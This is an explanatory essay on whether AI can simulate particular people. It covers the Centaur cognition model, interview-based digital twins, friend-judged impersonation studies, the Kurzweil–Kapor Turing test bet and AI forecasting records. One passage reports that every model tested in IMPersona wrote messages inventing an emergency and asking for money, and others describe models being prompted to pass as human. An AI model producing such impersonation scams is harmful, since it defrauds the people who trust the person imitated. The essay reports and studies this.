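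Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to predict people's behavior in psychology experiments. They gathered 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, for example between slot machines with unknown payouts, and wrote out each participant's session in plain English. Given the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, the resulting model, Centaur, assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

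Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a participant made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments scored 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the participant's real choice a 64% probability (e^−0.44), compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur therefore did better than the earlier models, though by a fairly modest margin, and people's choices remain hard to predict.

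Centaur still predicted people's choices better than a specialised model when magic carpets replaced the spaceships in a familiar game, and when an experiment had three slot machines instead of two. When it played a slot-machine game by itself, it scored 54.1 points on average, close to people's average of 52.8.

### The dispute over Centaur

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the data without understanding the tasks. They took the four tasks on which it did best and replaced the instructions with text that told it to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted the participants' actual choices, and it beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four. Xie and Zhu had already found, in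 *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, that Centaur kept much of its lead when they removed crucial information from the instructions.

The test with the letter J is less damaging than it looks, because the participants' earlier choices were still in the text and showed that they were not always pressing J. A person asked to predict their next choice would also have ignored the instruction. The test with only the choices is more damaging, because people tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and Centaur can use that habit without a description of what the choices are about. However, it did significantly better with the full text in every comparison, so it uses more than the habit. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the broader programme "is not refuted", but that the critics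 had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

Cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, as Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even a model that passed such tests might teach psychologists nothing, because a model can predict successfully without explaining anything.

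Binz and colleagues did not answer Live Science's questions before publication, and they do not appear to have issued a formal reply. Binz has said that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting people. The group has also used Centaur to look for explanations of behavior in a decision task. They found choices that Centaur predicted and a simple psychological model missed, and used these to improve the simple model. The improved version suggested that people combine several rules of thumb instead of weighing all the evidence. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes later work in which the group kept refining an interpretable model until it predicted about as well as Centaur.

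*Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Centaur for being on the way to a unified "model of behavior *sans* cognition". That is a fair criticism if the aim is a theory of the mind, but it describes what people predicted when they said weak AI would simulate human beings. Centaur's recital of 256 digits is a more serious problem for their prediction, because hardly anybody does that, so the model fails to match human behaviour.

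### How to build a digital twin

Centaur's only information about a participant is what they have done in the experiment. A digital twin has more information about the person, which developers can supply in three main ways.

- **In the prompt.** The developer puts an interview transcript or a set of survey answers before each question and tells the model to answer as that person.
- **By retrieval.** Software searches the person's old messages for passages similar to the current conversation and adds them to the prompt.
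- **By fine-tuning.** The developer trains the model on the person's messages. Each example consists of a conversation up to some point, and the model learns to produce the reply the person really sent.

Suppose a friend texts the twin, "I'm nervous about the trip." An interview in the twin's prompt may show that the person hates flying too. Retrieval might find a message from years ago about a bad landing. A fine-tuned twin may have neither fact but still reply as the person would, in lowercase and in no more than six words. Because the methods capture different things, developers often combine them.

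### A thousand interviews

The best-known digital twins come from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans chosen to reflect the country's population. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on topics ranging from their life story to their views on policing. To create each person's twin, the researchers put the whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt.

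The twins and the real participants then answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of people's lives and attitudes. The participants answered again two weeks later, because people are not entirely consistent and nobody could expect a twin to match someone better than they match themselves. Park and colleagues therefore used normalised accuracy:

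normalised accuracy = twin's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with their own earlier answers

The twins picked the person's answer 68.85% of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 85%, which here means that the twins got about 69% of the answers right.

Random guessing would be right 27% of the time, a normalised accuracy of 0.33. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. Twins given the two-hour interview scored 14 points higher, at 0.85. Most of that gain needed only a small part of the interview, since the twins still scored 0.79 when Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each transcript at random.

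The interviews did not help the twins in games where participants divided real money or decided whether to trust a partner; their errors were about as large as those of twins with only demographic facts. The twins also took part in five well-known social science experiments. The twins reproduced the same four results as the real participants, and the sizes of their effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the sizes among people. But a correlation does not measure whether the sizes match, and the twins' effects were far too large. In one experiment, the participants showed an effect of 0.33 standard deviations and the twins one of 2.97.

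### Nineteen harder studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave digital twins a much more demanding test. They used an existing collection, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), based on more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. In the collection's first tests, the twins were right 71.72% of the time and people repeated their own answers 81.72% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.88, slightly higher than Park's.

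Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, whose plans they had registered in advance. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how people feel about hiring by algorithm and whether they would share a particular article. Many of the questions were new, so their results could not have been in the language model's training data.

For each outcome, the researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 has an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

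| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given 500 of a person's answers were no more accurate, allowing for chance, than twins given 14 demographic facts, and barely more accurate than a model given no information about the person. The 500 answers improved correlation more, but it was still low, at 0.20. If answers follow a bell curve, twins with that correlation would rank two randomly chosen people correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

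Peng and colleagues found low correlations with every setup they tried: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the survey data, and twins built on Centaur. The highest was 0.23. The twins were also a poor substitute for a poll. Their average answer to a question was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the real average, an error comparable to that of a survey of ten people.

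The researchers identified five ways in which the twins distorted people.

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average they were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about anybody than to those of the people they represented.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer still to those of a model that knew only demographic facts.
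- **Uneven accuracy.** Twins did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins had more trust in other people than their originals did, and were more willing to accept algorithms in hiring.
- **Excessive rationality.** Twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions and to avoid common errors of judgement.

The last distortion had an exception. People tend to stick with an option already selected for them. Twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment. Well-known surveys and experiments can therefore make twins look more human than they are.

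### How 0.85 and 0.20 can both be true

Park's score is high and Peng's is low mostly because the two numbers measure different things. The twins from *Twin-2K-500* produced both kinds of result.

A twin can score well on accuracy by always giving the most common answer. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and 90% give the same answer again two weeks later. A twin that predicts yes for everybody will be right 80% of the time, and its normalised accuracy will be 80 ÷ 90, or 0.89. But its correlation with people's answers will be zero, because its predictions don't distinguish those who say yes from those who say no.

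Park and colleagues also reported high correlations for some measures, but they calculated them across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. Suppose Ana answers three questions with 1, 4 and 7, and Ben answers 2, 5 and 6. A model gives both of them the average answers, 1.5, 4.5 and 6.5. Across the three questions, these answers have a correlation of about 0.99 with both Ana's and Ben's, because the averages rise from the first question to the third, as both people's answers do. But the model's answers for the two people are identical, so nobody could use them to tell Ana from Ben.

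The results also depended on the questions. The General Social Survey asks about fairly stable things, such as religion and work, that often come up when people talk about their lives. In later work, Park and colleagues estimated that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. For example, a twin can infer that a full-time student probably has no boss. That is a fair use of the interview, but a life story helps less with an unfamiliar question about online advertising.

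The comparison is unfair to Peng's twins in one respect, because nobody divided their correlation by how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people's answers two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.7, the adjusted figure would be 0.28, which is still low. Companies that want to know who will buy a product, or campaigns that want to know who will vote, need a high correlation across people and can't rely on normalised accuracy.

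### Better data and a newer model

In a revised version of their paper, Park and colleagues responded to Peng's findings. They used Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and gave some twins survey answers as well as the interview. Twins given only demographic facts matched their own person's answers on 61% of the General Social Survey questions and a generic model's answers on 75%, as Peng's criticism would predict. Twins given both the interview and the survey answers matched their person on 73% and the generic model on 64%. The participants agreed with themselves 80% of the time.

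The richer twins had thus become more like the person than like the generic model. Most of the distortions that the researchers measured shrank by about half, but the twins did not become any less rational. In the games for money, no twin of this kind predicted a person's choices better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice. The twins also still exaggerated experimental effects, typically about fivefold.

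Interviews and surveys seem to record how people describe themselves much better than how they behave when money is at stake. The new twins are a real improvement over those of 2024, but the results come mostly from the same well-known survey and don't show that the new twins would do well on Peng's unfamiliar questions.

### Can a twin fool someone's friends?

An AI twin that matches a person's questionnaire answers may still be poor at conversation. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls Park's results the strongest evidence that AI can resemble a particular person, but points out that they cover a narrow part of the problem, because nobody who knew the participants was asked to tell them from their twins.

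Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *IMPersona*. They built AI versions of 12 people and recruited 114 of their friends, relatives and other acquaintances as judges. In each round, a judge chatted for three minutes with either the person they knew or an AI imitating that person, then said which it was. The topics ranged from whether pineapple belongs on pizza to a favourite holiday. The table shows how often judges thought they were chatting with the real person.

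| Partner | Taken for the real person |
|---|---|
| Real person | 71% |
| Llama, fine-tuned, with memory | 44% |
| Llama, fine-tuned, without memory | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 13% |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% |

The fine-tuned Llama had only 8 billion parameters and cost less than $5 to train, yet it did much better than the larger models. Each prompted model had a sample of the person's messages to copy but tended to sound too polished and enthusiastic, while fine-tuning got the style right. The memory system, which summarised years of messages and retrieved relevant events, added only two points, which could easily be chance. Fine-tuned models instead changed the subject abruptly. People's real messages often respond to events outside the conversation, so a model trained on them may have learned to change the subject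 without learning the reasons for doing so.

Even the best system fell well short of the 71% for real people. An unsuspecting friend would probably be easier to fool, though. Shi and colleagues found that every model they tested would write messages that made up an emergency and asked for money.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, directly compared friends and strangers as judges of AI versions of a person. They built five AI versions of a volunteer from about 73,000 messages the volunteer had sent them from ten years of private chats. Judges saw the volunteer's real reply to a question mixed in with the five AI replies and ranked all six by how likely they were to be genuine. Seven judges had been friends of the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had read a short profile.

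The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any of the artificial ones. The strangers preferred one of the AI versions to the real replies, by a margin far too large to be chance. The friends could compare each reply with the volunteer they knew, while the strangers, like the judges in San Diego, could only compare it with their idea of what such a person would write. A gap in this direction between the two groups is unsurprising, but its size is uncertain because the study had only one volunteer and 12 judges and used a small language model.

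Guo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made everyday chat sound more like the volunteer, while retrieval did more to improve answers about opinions and tastes. A fine-tuned model asked about films gave a short, natural answer that mentioned mysteries and science fiction. A model with retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. The best versions combined the two methods. Adding older messages helped only up to about eight years back, perhaps because the volunteer had changed.

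### The Personal Imitation Game

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a machine can imitate a person better than that person's friends can. In its Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two partners, someone the judge knows and an impersonator. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discourage personal questions that would immediately reveal the impersonator.

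The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three friends. Judges identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, which is not distinguishable from guessing.

They then built an AI version of the paper's lead author from 434,000 messages he had sent or received over about ten years. Before each reply, software retrieved the 50 most relevant passages from this archive and added them to a prompt containing his personality test results, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The language model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no fine-tuning. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that an AI was involved.

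The AI and a real friend of the author both impersonated him in ten rounds, and judges picked the AI as the author in seven. In 20 other rounds, the AI competed with the author himself, and judges picked the author in 13. These samples are too small to establish that the AI is better than a friend at passing for the author, or worse than the author himself. If judges guessed at random, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur in 34% of ten-round experiments, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 in 26% of 20-round experiments. If judges can pick the author over the AI 65% of the time, the researchers would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of showing that judges do better than chance.

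The design made things easier for the AI in some ways. The judges thought they were choosing between two people, and they could not ask about shared memories, which friends would normally use to check someone's identity. The author was also answering two chats at once in the rounds against his AI version, so he may have been a little less like himself. If friends can barely recognise each other in this game even when everyone is human, an AI that does about as well has not passed a very demanding test.

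Still, 14 of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had not suspected an AI. Those who noticed something wrong mostly complained that the AI overdid the author's habits, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. It also did not push back when one friend called it incompetent, though the real author would have. In another round, the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same conversation and did not respond to the remark.

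In these tests, the evidence that weak AI can simulate people is strongest where the judge has little to compare the simulation with. A friend can judge whether a reply sounds like the person being simulated and whether that person would have let the insult pass, while a stranger can judge only whether it sounds like somebody. However, all three conversation tests used small or old models, and Park's results with Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that newer ones would make better twins. Nobody appears to have tested a twin on a person's friends over weeks or months, when it would have to remember new events, change its mind for plausible reasons and talk about what happened yesterday.

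## What do forecasters expect next, and how good is their record?

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet and will give the $20,000 stake to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The bet requires a much harder test than the five-minute games in which GPT-4.5 outscored real people.

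### The rules of the bet

Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a committee of three picks three judges and three people who compete with one computer. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, take two of the committee's seats and agree on the third member. Each judge interviews each of the four contestants by text message for two hours, so a full trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The judges must not know the human contestants, even by reputation. All four contestants try to seem human, and any of them may invent a life story.

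Each judge then says whether each contestant is a person or a machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions.

- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

The ranking condition is the harder one. Suppose one judge identifies the computer and ranks it 1, while the other two take it for a person and rank it 2 and 3, giving it a median rank of 2. If the three people have medians of 4, 3 and 1, the computer's median is higher than only one of theirs, so it fails even though it fooled two judges.

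Even a perfect imitator could fail. If the judges could not tell the contestants apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the ranking condition 9 times in 16, or 56% of the time. The rules require at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee's choice could decide the bet. In three trials, a perfect imitator would have an 18% chance of passing all three and a 92% chance of passing at least one.

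The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by any machine, including an external computer. Read literally, that definition would stop a judge from running the transcripts through a detector such as GPTZero.

Kurzweil or a committee member can call for a session before 2029 by paying for it, although the Foundation need not run more than two early sessions. Kurzweil needs only one pass to win, so each extra attempt improves his chances.

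### The two men's arguments

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) each explained why he expected to win. Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies, senses and feelings, and that much of this knowledge has never been put into words. A computer that had scanned a whole library would therefore lack it, and a smart judge could expose the computer by asking about things everyone knows from living.

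Kurzweil treated hardware and software separately. He estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion operations per second (100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 operations), which he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach before 2020. The software would come from reverse engineering the brain, region by region, using ever better scanners. He expected this to succeed well within thirty years. The resulting AI would then educate itself by reading all human literature and millions of websites. Kurzweil agreed with Kapor that responding to emotion was the heart of the test, but he thought engineers could reproduce emotion like any other brain function.

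Kurzweil expected the software to come from scanning brains, but nobody built today's language models that way. He was right that a machine could learn a great deal by reading, which was the part of his plan that Kapor attacked most directly. Questions about human experiences did little to help identify the machines in San Diego. Kapor's argument may still hold for experiences that people seldom describe well, such as a rock climber's fear.

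Kurzweil also argued that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test without fully human intelligence. Telling GPT-4.5 to be slangy and offhand doubled its win rate, so the short tests were not properly designed in this sense. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil had already rejected the claim that Eugene Goostman passed and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

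The bet is still open in December 2026. Its official page showed no winner in April, and nobody appears to have held a session under its rules since. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported the San Diego results in June, but they don't count towards the bet. In September, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, on the Hungarian site itmania.hu, reported that Kurzweil was standing by his date of about 2029.

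### Surviving for two hours

A machine that usually survives five minutes of questioning might still fail a two-hour interview. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of unmasking it in each five-minute stretch. Two hours contain 24 such stretches, so the machine's chance of surviving them all is 0.95 multiplied by itself 24 times:

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

It would survive about 29% of the interviews. To meet the bet's first condition, it must survive with at least two of the three judges, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.29² × 0.71 + 0.29³, or about 21%. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

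| Chance of unmasking in each five minutes | Survives two hours with one judge | Survives with at least two of three judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 88% |
| 3% | 48% | 47% |
| 5% | 29% | 21% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% |

Small differences in the five-minute rate therefore become large differences over two hours. Cutting the rate from 5% to 1% would turn a likely failure into a likely pass on a two-hour test, even though detecting the improvement would take hundreds of five-minute games.

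The calculation assumes that each stretch is independent. This is probably false, because a judge who has noticed nothing after an hour is likely to be a poor judge or to have run out of good questions. Suppose half of all judges have a 10% chance of unmasking the machine in each five-minute stretch and the other half never unmask it. The average rate in the first five minutes is still 5%, but the machine survives 8% of two-hour interviews with the good judges and all of those with the bad ones, which averages 54%.

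Other failures of independence make the machine easier to detect. A long conversation gives it more chances to contradict itself. If it mentions one fact about its invented life in each stretch, it has made 24 claims by the end, and a careful judge could compare 276 pairs of them. It may also keep to its persona less well as the conversation gets longer.

The three judges are not independent either, since they might all know the same trick. If the machine always fooled either all three or none, its chance of fooling at least two would be 29% rather than 21%. A judge who becomes suspicious after ten minutes may also change their mind before giving a verdict at the end.

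The experiments don't help much in choosing a realistic rate. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted fifteen minutes, an eighth of the bet's two hours, and the extra time probably helped judges only a little.

### Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus is a website that collects people's probabilities for future events and combines them. Manifold is a prediction market where people trade with play money. A "yes" share pays a fixed amount if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a share priced at 54% of that amount is treated as a 54% forecast.

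Metaculus forecasters thought an AI was more likely to pass the bet's Turing Test before 2030 than Manifold traders did. In October 2025, the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85%, with 525 forecasters. A month later, a Manifold market with the same wording stood at 55%, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Manifold's largest market on the bet had 985 traders and stood at 54% in June 2026, according to Reeves's *Markets by Daniel Reeves*.

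Manifold's traders may be less confident in AI, but they may also be less sure that anyone will hold a fair test and enter a suitable machine. Kurzweil wins only if AI becomes good enough and then passes an official test. If the chance of the first is 90% and the chance of the second, given the first, is 60%, his chance of winning is 54%. A forecaster with the same view of AI who puts the second chance at 94% would give him about an 85% chance. A smaller Manifold market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, counts only the Foundation's own test and stood at 60% in July 2025.

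A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* thought Kurzweil should lose on a technicality, because no company would train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, since Jones and Bergen got commercial models to pose as human with a page of instructions and no special training. A company might refuse to enter its best model, but Kurzweil could use a published model that anyone can run.

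Metaculus also asks about a stricter test in *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The test must last at least two hours, and the judges and human contestants must understand AI and its usual failings. The judges do their best to expose the machine, and the human contestants to prove they are human. In October 2025 the median forecast was 10 May 2029, and the middle half of the distribution ran from November 2026 to October 2033.

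Those figures imply a roughly 54% chance that a machine will pass before 2030, compared with 85% for the bet on the same site. The bet's rules don't require expert judges, which could explain much of the gap, though different people answered the two questions.

Traders on *AGI When?* bet on the year in which an AI could pass a high-quality test. The headline figure is easy to misread because it is an average of all the possible years, weighted by their prices, and the last option covers 2049 and everything after it. At one point the headline was 2031, although a trader added up the prices and found a 62% chance of success by the end of 2029. In May 2026 the headline was 2046. A median is more informative, because a fairly small shift of money into the last option can move the average by years.

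The columnist Rob Toews predicted in *Forbes* that an AI would pass a Turing test for speech in 2025. Manifold's market on the prediction, *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech*, put the chance at 76% in November 2025 but resolved to "no" on 15 December. The market had only 18 traders, and its outcome depended on Toews's own verdict. One miss doesn't show that the traders were badly calibrated, since events with a 76% chance should fail to happen about a quarter of the time. But that autumn's speech-to-speech test gave no reason for such a high figure, since the best system scored less than half as well as people.

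### The Loebner medals

Several Metaculus questions use a standard from the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing-style contest that Hugh Loebner agreed to fund in 1990. *The Turing Test Today* describes a bronze medal and $2,000 each year for the most human-like program, and a gold medal and $100,000 for the first program whose answers nobody could tell from a person's. There was also a silver medal with a $25,000 prize. The bronze went to the best entry however poor it was, and nobody ever won the silver or gold.

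According to jeffy124's *ALICE Takes Medal At AI Competition*, a program in 2001 could win a silver medal by convincing half the judges in a text conversation, while gold required speech. Later rules for gold also required the program to understand images and sound.

Most entries for the Loebner Prize were elaborate successors to ELIZA. *It's That Time of Year Again* (Stern, 2005) noted that the 2005 finalists included Eugene Goostman and Rollo Carpenter's Jabberwacky. After the first contest, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1993) had argued that the prize had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful result, and that it came far too early for the technology. Shieber was largely right, because for years the contest rewarded programs that dodged questions amusingly, and the method that eventually produced good conversation came from elsewhere.

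The contest last ran in 2019, in a format without judges, just before language models could have been serious contenders. GPT-4.5 would arguably have earned silver under the 2001 rule, since it won most of its games, but it would still be a long way from winning Kurzweil's bet. A forecast of when AI will "pass the Turing test" can therefore be wrong by years simply because the forecaster had different rules in mind.

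The end of the contest also left some forecasting questions with no way to settle them. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) had five forecasters and a median forecast of July 2031 when the site resolved it as "ambiguous", about a month after it opened. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters and a final forecast of 60%. In December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts and still unresolved.

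Researchers have little reason to revive the contest. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a centre for AI research at Cambridge, notes that the field largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago. A machine might therefore be able to pass a long test well before anyone arranges one.

### A date that kept moving

The most popular of these forecasts is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which had 1,675 forecasters in September 2025. "Weakly general" here means that a single system can do four things:

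- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner medal;
- work out what pronouns refer to in sentences that require common sense;
- score well on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of its pages;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

The early medians in the table come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

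| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| 2022 | October 2042 | 20 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | 3 |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | 1.6 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2 |

Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was released, the median forecast moved nearly 17 years closer. Forecasters had clearly not expected language models to improve so fast. Since then, the predicted date has moved later by almost a year each year, even though AI has improved a great deal.

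The rules explain much of this. Leading models have been good at the pronoun puzzles and school maths for years. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the silver test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against an early date because the rules include the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and require a unified system. Few companies have a commercial reason to train their main model on that game. The median therefore reflects both when AI will be able to meet all four conditions and when somebody will bother to try.

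### Surveys of AI researchers

Asking many experts the same questions avoids relying on those who volunteer a bold prediction. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 about when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Five of the tasks involve speech or answering people in writing, and the median forecast dates for all five have now passed.

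| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Serve a bank's customers by telephone as well as a human operator | 2024 | Not clearly met |
| Read a text aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 2025 | Met for short clips at most |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Met by 2023 |
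| Give good answers to factual questions with no single right answer | 2026 | Met by 2023 |

AI managed the written tasks about three years earlier than forecast, but the spoken ones came on time or are late. Synthetic voices are still less convincing in a conversation than in a short clip, and no study has shown a machine doing a telephone operator's whole job as well as a person.

An error of three years over a decade is respectable. The researchers' forecasts for these tasks were much better than the much shorter-term forecasts by Canton and the World Economic Forum's experts. The tasks were specific, checkable, and fairly close to what existing systems could do.

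The surveys look much worse on broad questions. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), 2,778 researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the answer had been about 2060. The 2023 researchers were also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and that answer was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers should be close. They are 69 years apart, which means the forecasts depend too heavily on the question's wording to be a reliable guide to dates.

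### Why predictions of dates are usually poor

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave dates for human-level AI. The dates showed no sign of converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everybody else. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. Failed predictions showed the same pattern as those whose dates had not yet arrived.

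People who publish a date may be more excited about AI than their colleagues, which would bias the collection. Still, it gives little reason to trust somebody's date merely because they work in the field. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with earlier research showing that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Somebody who predicts human-level AI in 20 years may get one result in a career, whereas a weather forecaster gets one the next day.

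Researchers have found that predictions based on explicit models generally do better than those based on an expert's overall impression. With an explicit model, a forecaster can break a problem into parts, state the assumptions about each, and let others check them. The researchers also propose testing a model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still work. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test because the growth reflects the averaged work of thousands of engineers and depends on no single discovery.

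Kurzweil's argument holds for hardware but not for software. If Google's researchers had not invented the transformer in 2017, computers would still have become faster, but chatbots might have arrived years later. The paper calls predictable progress "grind" and unpredictable progress "insight". Its example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers. Nobody in 2014 could have given a sensible date for its solution.

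By 2020, progress in conversation depended more on steady, incremental work, because Meena's results had linked better conversation to better text prediction. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected something like ChatGPT within a few years. Few people extended it, and that year the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 2050.

Reputation was also a poor guide to accuracy in the paper's case studies. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, were the best-qualified people in the world, and their plan was careful and well structured. They still expected significant progress on language or abstraction in one summer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in computing, but in 1965 he correctly predicted that AI's early successes would lead to disappointment.

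Volunteers who checked Kurzweil's predictions from a 1999 book found them surprisingly good, but his own assessment of how well he had done was very inaccurate. His inaccurate self-assessment is a good reason to let a committee decide the bet.

### What the sceptics got right

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated forecasts, which he has graded every year since. Many of the dates are lower limits ("no earlier than" a given year). One forecast is for a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns. Brooks expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and widespread use no earlier than 2025.

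Brooks's forecast was one of the best about conversation made in the 2010s. ChatGPT came out a month before his earliest date for a demonstration, and gained a memory of past conversations only later. The digital twin that greeted a friend the same way three times suggests that the part about repeated patterns is still partly unmet. Brooks also specified what he meant, whereas Canton's "general conversational AI" could mean almost anything.

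Brooks has long warned against confusing performance with competence. When a person speaks well about medicine, listeners can reasonably infer that the person could also examine a patient. They make the same inference about machines, often wrongly. His warning applies to forecasts based on the five-minute games, which show that a model can carry on a short chat but provide very little evidence of how it would behave as a companion for a year.

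Other sceptics claimed more than the evidence supported. Dreyfus claimed that computers could not handle the ambiguity of ordinary language, which language models now do routinely. Satinder Baveja didn't expect Siri to communicate like a person in his lifetime, and that already looks too pessimistic for text. These sceptics knew what existing methods could not do and, in a mistake similar to the enthusiasts', assumed that nobody would soon find a better one.

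The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who wins if AI can do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus will give only $2,000 if he does, so the terms are fair only if Brundage has about a 91% chance of winning. In June 2026, traders on the prediction market Manifold put his chance at 25%. The tasks require the ability of leading human experts, so Marcus could win even if ordinary conversation with an AI had become as good as anyone in the 2010s hoped.
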